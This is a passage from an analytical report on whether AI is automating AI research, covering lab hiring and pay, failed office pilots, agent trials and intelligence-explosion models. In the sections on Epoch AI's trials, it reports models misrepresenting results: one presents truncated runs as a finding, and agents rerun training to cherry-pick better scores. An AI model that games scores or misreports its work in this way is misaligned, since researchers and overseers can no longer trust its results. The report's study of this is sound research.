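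| Period | Anthropic's staff | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5-fold |
| 2024 | 300 to 940 | 3.1-fold |
| January 2025 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7-fold |

Anthropic clearly still relies on people, but its workforce is growing no faster than before, while METR found that the company's models are improving about twice as fast. Faster hiring is therefore unlikely to have caused the acceleration, unless researchers make up a much larger share of recent hires than they used to.

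Figures for OpenAI are less complete. Its staff roughly doubled in 2023, from 375 in February to 770 later that year. In July 2026, it planned to more than triple its Dublin staff to 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). A comparable count for Google DeepMind is hard to find because DeepMind is part of a much larger company.

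Total headcount is a poor measure of demand for researchers, because it also includes sales, support and administration. A company whose revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's needs more people to serve customers even if it needs no new researchers. OpenAI's Dublin expansion covers business operations as well as research and engineering. OpenAI's best-known hires of 2026 include ServiceNow's marketing chief and the head of Google Cloud's partner programs, along with a prominent researcher from Meta, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*.

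### What the labs pay

Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that the average Anthropic employee cost the company $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion employee bill, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). The rest, which covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $450,000 a year per person.

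OpenAI's British subsidiary, which had an average of 110 staff in 2025, spent even more per head that year, about £2.3 million, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

The largest reported pay packages come from Meta's recruiting drive, which began in 2025. Kabir writes that one researcher reportedly joined for more than $1 billion and left in September 2026 after a year. Such offers are rare, but competition has pushed total annual pay for sought-after AI specialists above $1 million.

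Pay also seems to be rising. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were almost six times those of a year earlier. Anthropic attributes the increase to a larger workforce, but if the workforce grew at its average rate of 2.7-fold a year, the cost per employee must also have roughly doubled. Stock accounts for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase, so part of the rise may reflect investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic more than the going rate for researchers.

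### What partial automation does to a researcher's value

A researcher can become more valuable as AI takes over more of the work, although the skeptical argument assumes the opposite. In a simple model where AI does nine-tenths of every project instantly and at no cost, each researcher can finish ten times as many projects.

If a project is worth $2 million to the lab and used to take one researcher a year, a researcher who now completes ten such projects a year produces $20 million of value annually, up from $2 million.

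The extra projects are probably less valuable, since a lab tries its best ideas first. If the next project is worth only $500,000, an additional researcher still adds $5 million a year. An additional researcher would be worth less than before only if the value of the next project fell more than tenfold.

A shortage of chips could cause a fall that large. The table uses the formulas from the pizzeria example to show how much progress one more researcher adds, compared with a lab with no AI help. The number of researchers stays the same. The lab's chips grow in step with its projects in the second column and stay fixed in the last two.

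| Share of work people must do | Chips grow with projects | Same chips, elasticity 1 | Same chips, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third columns, a researcher's value rises with each step until people have nothing left to do, then drops to zero. Pay would rise right up to full automation, so someone watching it would get no warning.

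In the last column, where the elasticity is 0.5, another researcher soon adds little, as the skeptics expect, because the lab has more ideas ready to test than chips to test them on. How easily labor can replace compute in AI research is disputed. The column also assumes that the lab buys no more chips, but labs have been buying them very quickly.

This model therefore predicts high pay in late 2026, when AI does much of the work at frontier labs but people still direct it. The skeptical argument counts against the claim that AI can already do all the research, but no leading lab claims this.

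High pay isn't evidence for automation either. Labs were already doubling or tripling their staff in 2023, when AI could do little research, so fierce competition for researchers is about as likely without automation as with partial automation.

### Who gains

The model treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it leaves out how automation could affect some researchers' pay differently from others'. Suppose a lab has 10 scientists who choose experiments and 90 engineers who write the code for them. If AI took over the coding, the lab could run many more experiments, but it would be short of people who can choose them well. It would bid up the pay of the 10 scientists and of people with the same skill at other labs. The engineers would gain only if they could learn to choose experiments too.

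Average pay could then rise while the lab hired fewer junior engineers. Pay would rise less if the remaining work were easy, because many people could compete for the jobs. A pay package worth hundreds of millions of dollars therefore suggests that the work AI cannot yet do is valuable and that few people can do it. That fits other evidence that AI's research judgment lags behind its coding.

### Other reasons for high pay

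Competition between labs is part of the explanation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share-sale filing that its core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If, for example, reaching that goal a month before a competitor were worth $2 billion, a researcher who brought it forward by a week would be worth about $500 million, even if AI took over their job the next day. A lab that expects full automation soon could therefore pay more for researchers than one that expects it in 20 years.

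Researchers also know things that rivals would like to know, such as which training methods worked and which expensive ideas failed. A lab that hires someone from a competitor can save months of experiments without receiving any documents. Paying researchers more reduces the risk of losing this knowledge to rivals. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that labs treat it as valuable.

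The cost of computing gives labs another reason to pay well. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly three times the $3.2 billion it spent on personnel. It also had $637 billion of computing commitments and has to make minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). A researcher who directs $20 million of computing a year and gets 10% more out of it than the next-best candidate is worth an extra $2 million a year.

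Competition between labs and the secrets researchers know could keep pay high whether or not AI does much of the research. The computing explanation is more informative about automation, because it holds only while people's decisions still affect how well a lab uses its chips. Partial automation would strengthen it, since researchers who work faster start more experiments and so direct more computing. Nobody outside the labs can say how much each reason contributes.

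### Patterns that would be more informative

Changes in whom labs hire would reveal more than the level of pay. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed how to track the automation of AI research. It suggests that a lab that laid off entry-level research engineers while hiring research scientists would probably be expecting to automate the engineers' work soon.

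There is little public evidence on this. 杨 reports that Anthropic puts "talent density" ahead of headcount in its 2026 filing, but a company can claim that whatever mix of junior and senior people it hires.

FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an archive of job advertisements, recorded 749 open jobs at OpenAI on August 21, 2026. The ten that had been open longest were all in research or engineering, including a safety research job first advertised more than three years earlier. OpenAI may be struggling to fill these jobs, but it could also be leaving the advertisements up permanently and hiring many people through each one. Yearly counts of junior and senior research hires would be much better evidence, and labs could publish them without revealing any research.

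Another possible sign is a fall in labor's share of spending. 杨 reports that Anthropic's personnel costs fell from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That drop mostly reflects how fast revenue grew. Labor's share of research spending would be more relevant. Personnel made up 26% of Anthropic's combined spending on personnel and computing in the first half of 2026, but that total includes sales staff and the chips that serve customers.

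Even a clean figure for labor's share would be ambiguous, because the share would fall if AI agents replaced people but also if a lab bought more chips for larger training runs. Toner and colleagues propose a more specific measure, the ratio of computing power used for experiments designed mainly by AI to that used for experiments designed mainly by people. A steep rise in this ratio would show that a lab's leaders trusted AI to choose experiments, the part of research where its abilities are most in doubt.

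Rising output from a fixed staff would be the most direct evidence that AI is automating research. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, but revenue doesn't measure research output. Fried reports similar figures for the chip designer Nvidia, at $7.2 million, and the server maker Supermicro, at $5.6 million, so a company can reach that level just by selling expensive computing. A better test would be whether a lab could stop hiring researchers and keep up its pace of improvement for a year. Anthropic and OpenAI were still hiring in 2026, so neither has run that test.

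Distinguishing the labs-first view from the broad-automation view requires comparing hiring at labs with hiring at other employers. The labs-first view would gain support if labs stopped hiring junior engineers a few years before software companies and banks did, and the broad-automation view would gain support if they all stopped at about the same time.

Continued hiring everywhere could mean that automation had stalled, or it could fit what Toner and colleagues describe as an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. In that second case, research might speed up a great deal while labs went on hiring. Observers could recognize it only by knowing what researchers do all day as well as how many there are. Tasks that kept changing but never ran out would support the part of the slow-adoption view that expects people to go on limiting the pace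 of research.

Hiring could also be a late sign of automated research. Toner and colleagues point out that if AI took over research quickly, it could sideline employees before a lab changed whom it hired or fired. A lab would also have a reason to keep paying researchers it no longer needed, because those who left could take its secrets to a rival.

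## Whether AI's failures in ordinary firms predict failure at AI research

Many companies have tried AI in small pilot projects and then dropped it or found no measurable gain. Skeptics infer that AI is far from automating AI research, since a model that can't process invoices reliably seems unlikely to design a better model.

The failure of AI pilots in ordinary firms predicts failure at AI research only if the pilots fail because of weaknesses in the model. A pilot can also fail because of the company, for example if nobody gives the model access to the invoices it needs. The table sorts common causes of failure by whether an AI lab would face them in its own research.

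| Cause of failure | Would a lab face it in its own research? |
|---|---|
| Mistakes on long tasks | Yes, though tests catch some of them |
| Weak judgment on open-ended work | Yes, in choosing experiments and interpreting results |
| Poor use of unwritten knowledge | Yes, though labs record much of their work automatically |
| Misleading reports of results | Yes |
| Software that only people can operate easily | Rarely, because most AI research runs through code |
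| No permission to see files or change systems | Less often, because the lab owns the systems |
| Missing data | Less often, because experiments produce their own data |
| Staff who don't want to use AI | Rarely |

### Weaknesses that would also hamper research

Small error rates add up over a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the project, the agent completes only 36% of its projects, whether they are tax filings or experiments.

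The agent completes many more projects if its mistakes are easy to catch. If tests catch 90% of its mistakes and it redoes those steps, it completes 90% of its projects, compared with 59% if tests catch only half. An agent could therefore be unreliable in an office and fairly reliable in a lab without being any more skilled at the lab's work. But research has hidden mistakes too, such as an experiment that runs smoothly and measures the wrong thing.

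Weak judgment is harder to fix with tests. A manager deciding which customers to pursue and a researcher deciding which experiment to run both have no known right answer to check against, and developers can't easily train a model on decisions that nobody can grade.

AI research, like work in ordinary firms, also relies on knowledge that nobody has set out in one place. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from thousands of Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The information in that test was at least written down, but people learn much of the rest through experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little sign of learning from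 playing a complex board game over and over. A researcher with the same weakness would keep repeating failed experiments.

These shared demands are the basis of Erdil and Barnett's argument that AI able to replace researchers could already have replaced many office workers.

### Obstacles that labs mostly avoid

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing platform Substack. The job normally takes him about two hours and requires no special expertise. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that Claude failed to copy the whole text at once and ended up reading the article from screenshots. ChatGPT's agent moved the main text but invented the footnotes.

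The agents had trouble mainly because they had to operate web pages designed for people. According to Epoch AI, time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but were growing about as fast, doubling roughly twice a year. At that pace, the gap amounts to a delay of about three years. An agent that helps an accountant may have to click through an old bookkeeping program, but an agent that does AI research can usually write and run code directly. This kind of failure is therefore a reason to expect automation to reach AI labs before ordinary firms.

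An insurer may also need legal approval before a model can open customers' files, while an AI lab can let its agents read its own code and experiment records. Security rules still restrict those agents, as OpenAI's limits on work with its Astra model showed. Labs also have fewer users who are reluctant to work with AI. Many of the developers METR tried to recruit for its second trial refused to work without AI.

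A failed pilot is therefore weak evidence about how well models would do AI research unless we know why it failed. Trials are more useful when the employer is willing and the models have access and background information, because any remaining failures are more likely to come from the models.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI ran a trial of this kind in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each got one attempt at each task and no human help.

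*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had handed it in, and the criteria the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score does not mean they could do 65% of the work.

GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that is especially relevant to AI research. In a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A lab that trusted this result could have spent months following it up. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on designing experiments and interpreting results.

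A November round of tests included newer models, but still none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Missing permissions and reluctant staff can't explain these results. Allowing only one attempt might explain some of them, since a new employee would get comments on a first draft. In the February test, however, Ho gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds on an article it had written and still found it easier to start again, though that was a much older model. AI has also become good enough at some of Epoch AI's tasks. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

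### Code that passes tests but not review

Automated tests overstate AI's ability even in software, where it looks strongest. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check solutions to 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

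Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automated grading.

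Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The functional failures matter more for research, because code that doesn't work as intended can produce a false result. Untidy code does little harm in an experiment, since a researcher may run it for a week and then delete it. Style matters more in the training software that a whole lab shares.

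METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The agents could not respond to reviewers' comments, and METR thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the exact share is out of date. The study still shows that a test score can be much higher than the share of work an employer would accept.

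### Tests of AI research itself

The strongest evidence against a general failure at research comes from Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of undesirable behavior, including deception, out of AI models. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety scores and the researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

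Anthropic also gave the agents the researchers' ideas to start from, but this did not improve the agents' results. On these problems, weak research taste evidently did not limit the agents much. But people had chosen the problems and the benchmarks, and the agents could keep testing and revising methods in a way a person with eight hours could not.

Repeated attempts are very valuable when a clear score shows which ones worked. If only 2% of an agent's ideas work but it can test 100 of them, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. An insurance clerk can't work this way, because each customer needs a correct answer to their particular claim. An agent that would be useless in the clerk's job could therefore make progress in research.

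Repeated attempts also reward luck, as Epoch AI found when it tested whether agents could invent a training method. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and compared their methods with a human-devised one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable's method brought no improvement.

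Both agents overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores, even though they had written in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies randomly by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the average, and a researcher who doesn't know about the other nine may think the method works.

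GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short of its results, so the agents lacked more than ideas. The comparison is demanding, because most human projects don't produce a publishable method either, and it covers only one method. Even so, it is better evidence about automated research than failed office pilots are. It also shows that a numerical score is not enough if the agent can exploit noise in it.

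### Whether models can recognize good research ideas

Labs can't test every idea, because experiments use scarce chips. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that judging an idea before using compute on it is a fundamental bottleneck, and that existing benchmarks rarely test this skill.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in AI safety research. Claude wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher's scores would favor the same proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected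 from guessing.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Fable did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs that compared answers to different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suggest that in such pairs, models focus too much on how well each proposal answers the question. A specific bias like that might be easier to fix than a general lack of judgment.

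The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would have worked. A model could disagree with them and be right, and Anthropic's alignment experiment illustrates that experts' ideas are not always the best. But given the low scores, a lab that wants AI to choose its research would have little reason to trust those choices without testing them.

In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses in which AI's taste in experiments exceeds that of human experts and is doubling every three months. Those analyses conflict with TASTE, probably in part because designing a good experiment and ranking proposals are different skills that are both called "taste".

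### How closely the skills move together

If coding, research and office skills all improved together, failure at one would be good evidence of failure at the others. All three have improved over time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8% with Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though better supporting software may account for some of the increase.

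Comparisons between models are less clear-cut. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including AI self-improvement, software, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it bad at software engineering. This gap could be partly due to chance, since there were fewer than 20 tasks per field on average. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found a similar pattern for an earlier version, which led Epoch AI's overall index but did worse than Fable 5.1 on software.

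Research judgment looks even more separate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents but scored near chance on TASTE. The comparison covers too few models for a reliable correlation, and TASTE's margins of error are wide, but a high coding score clearly does not guarantee good research judgment.

Office benchmarks may also understate this difference. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three and found that their tasks were well defined and mostly self-contained. A model could do well on both coding and office tests because both leave out the open-ended parts of the job.

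Two AI skills can improve together and still become good enough for an employer at very different times. Visual computer use and software work have improved at about the same rate, but computer use has been about three years behind. Even a perfect correlation between skills therefore would not show which kind of work AI automates first.

### Which failures to count

If a model misreads an experiment or exaggerates a result despite having the access and background it needs, that weakness would also hold back AI research. So would a failure to choose good questions, although the tests of this are small and their results partly conflict. Trouble with an office program, missing permissions and staff who ignore a tool are poor evidence of how well a model would do research. Untidy code and scattered information fall in between, because their importance depends on how a lab organizes its work.

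The weaknesses that carry over to AI research are stronger evidence against full automation than against a large speed-up. If an agent spends an hour on an experiment that would take a person two days, and a researcher spends another hour finding its mistake, the lab still saves most of the time. OpenAI's researchers already work this way, and they step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents complete successfully. The saving disappears if checking the work takes as long as doing it, or if nobody notices the mistake.

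## Whether research can keep accelerating without the wider economy

Better AI does more research, which improves AI further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Progress keeps speeding up only if the extra research more than makes up for the added difficulty, and only if the lab can keep paying for chips, power and staff.

### The condition for acceleration

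Economists often describe technological progress with a simple equation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI software. Leaving out a constant, it is

growth rate of software efficiency = (research effort)^λ ÷ (software efficiency)^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once efficiency has doubled.

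Now suppose that AI does all the research and the lab's stock of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the equation becomes

growth rate of software efficiency = (software efficiency)^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. Forecasters usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β. In steady growth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles, so each doubling of input has to more than double efficiency. The lab then gains more AI researchers than it needs to keep up the old pace.

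Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both outcomes with a lab whose chips can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case, and 1.5 times as many in the other. The table continues both cases for five doublings.

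| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months taken, r = 0.63 | Papers needed, r = 1.7 | Months taken, r = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Below the threshold, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and five doublings take 26 months. Above it, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and five take six months. Taken literally, the second case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, but physical limits would slow progress before then.

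Progress can still be fast for a while if r is below the threshold of 1. Forethought considers a lab with an r of 0.7 whose first doubling takes a month. Its software improves about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly with a year of current AI progress, including gains from more chips. The labs-first view could therefore still be right with an r somewhat below 1, if a transformative system were close when the fast progress began.

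### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet fully automated AI research, so forecasters estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in the number of human researchers. Forethought relies mainly on an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

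Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI, but only one of the three 90% intervals excludes values below 1. Two of Chan's co-authors also wrote the Forethought report, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at this level and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast in about 1.5 years. Their starting point is the present pace, with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. But the averages they use imply a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Most models of research rule that out, because people working in parallel tend to duplicate each other's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

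The historical estimates may also be too high. Labs were buying far more chips over the same years, and some improvements credited to researchers worked only because of those chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out gains from the later stages of training, and including them would raise r.

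Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a 60% chance that such an explosion, if it happens, would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

### Before AI does all the research

These estimates describe a lab that has already automated everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before that and finds that AI has to improve fast enough in two ways, by taking over more research tasks and by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does.

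Lower running costs and new abilities can't make up for each other. If AI gets cheaper to run but learns no new tasks, the lab has to wait for people to do the rest, and if it learns new tasks without getting cheaper, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models.

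Each kind of improvement has its own version of r. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, using METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold of 1. The uncertainty intervals for both extend well below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects poor measurement of that rate. The model also leaves out experimental compute, and including it would probably lower the figure.

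In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They assume an r of 1, based on recent growth in software efficiency and research inputs. In their data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, that 4.5-point gain must double research productivity, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

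Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, which works out to about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, even though the staff probably overestimated the gain. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more as models improve. This is decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself by early 2026, but weak evidence about what would happen in 2027.

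### Experiment compute

The main objection to a software-only acceleration is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI would then have thousands of times as many researchers but fewer chips for experiments, because the AI researchers run on chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

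How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, compute can probably replace labor easily.

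Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58, so labor and compute are good substitutes. But a small experiment may reveal little about a huge model, so Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimate then fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

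The two results conflict because frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper. If the price of computing halves while a lab's largest model becomes ten times bigger, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. If the lab then spends a larger share of its budget on computing, it may be buying more computing because the price fell, which suggests that computing can replace people. It may instead be paying more for experiments because they got more expensive and it can't do without them.

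The table shows what r has to be under each possibility if the lab's chips are fixed. The middle row uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a 1% increase in research labor speeds up software progress by 0.55%.

| Elasticity between labor and experiment compute | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55) |
| Below 1 | Each improvement makes the next one easier to find |

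Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers produce an explosion without AI. The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet, since only the highest historical estimate for AI itself, 1.9, is above 1.8. An explosion with a fixed supply of chips therefore probably requires labor to replace compute fairly easily.

The data are too weak to show whether research can keep accelerating without the wider economy. They consist of only 27 observations, one per lab per year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training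 runs only 10%. The fixed ratio especially weakens the near-zero estimate, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

An elasticity near zero also fits badly with METR's finding that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The elasticity could still be near zero if Anthropic was short of researchers rather than chips until recently, or if extra experiment compute explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

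Labs might also learn to rely on smaller experiments. Researchers already use small training runs to predict how large ones will turn out, and AI could improve those predictions. If a lab could learn reliably from experiments that used a thousandth of the compute of its largest training run, it could run a thousand times as many as it could at full scale. But a better method of prediction raises the number of experiments only once, so the predictions would have to keep improving as AI did to sustain the acceleration.

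### Other bottlenecks

In a note on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026) lists several other ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and of compute for training or for running AI researchers. METR does not consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The July note makes no forecast for a particular year, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. That supports the labs-first view in the short run, though an acceleration that lasts a year could easily fade the year after.

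Training time is the simplest limit. A frontier training run can take three months or more. If a lab had to train a model from scratch for every doubling of efficiency, each doubling would take at least three months, however many researchers the lab had. Labs can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model in the later stages of training, and more efficient methods can shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

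AI may also run out of the improvements it is good at finding. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. METR's agents behaved much like this in the NanoGPT speedrun.

Amdahl's law also applies here. If training a model requires two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double. Progress would be fast at first and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other step, so a forecast extrapolated from the early progress would be too high.

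AI might instead get much better at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. Computers can check results in coding and mathematics, whereas a model learning biology may have to wait for laboratory results. A narrow acceleration would count as a success at automated AI research but might not produce transformative AI. It could still become broad if better optimizers found a way for models to learn from much less data.

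### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. AI can help design better chips, and revenue from AI can pay for more of them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one model. AI can speed up research on software, on chips and in the rest of the economy, and each kind of research can make the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

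Cunningham and colleagues build on this model and state the condition for AI progress as a sum:

strength of the software loop + strength of the loops that run through revenue > 1

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in capability raises a lab's revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more spending on chips and data raises capability by 0.8%, the loop's strength is 0.4. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but together the two loops total 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating. So a lab whose software loop is too weak by itself could still sustain an acceleration if its customers paid for enough chips.

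Davidson and colleagues calibrate their own condition using labor's share of income, past returns to research and the share of tasks that AI does. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary, they report that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating chip research counts several times as much as automating the production of ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly than returns to other research.

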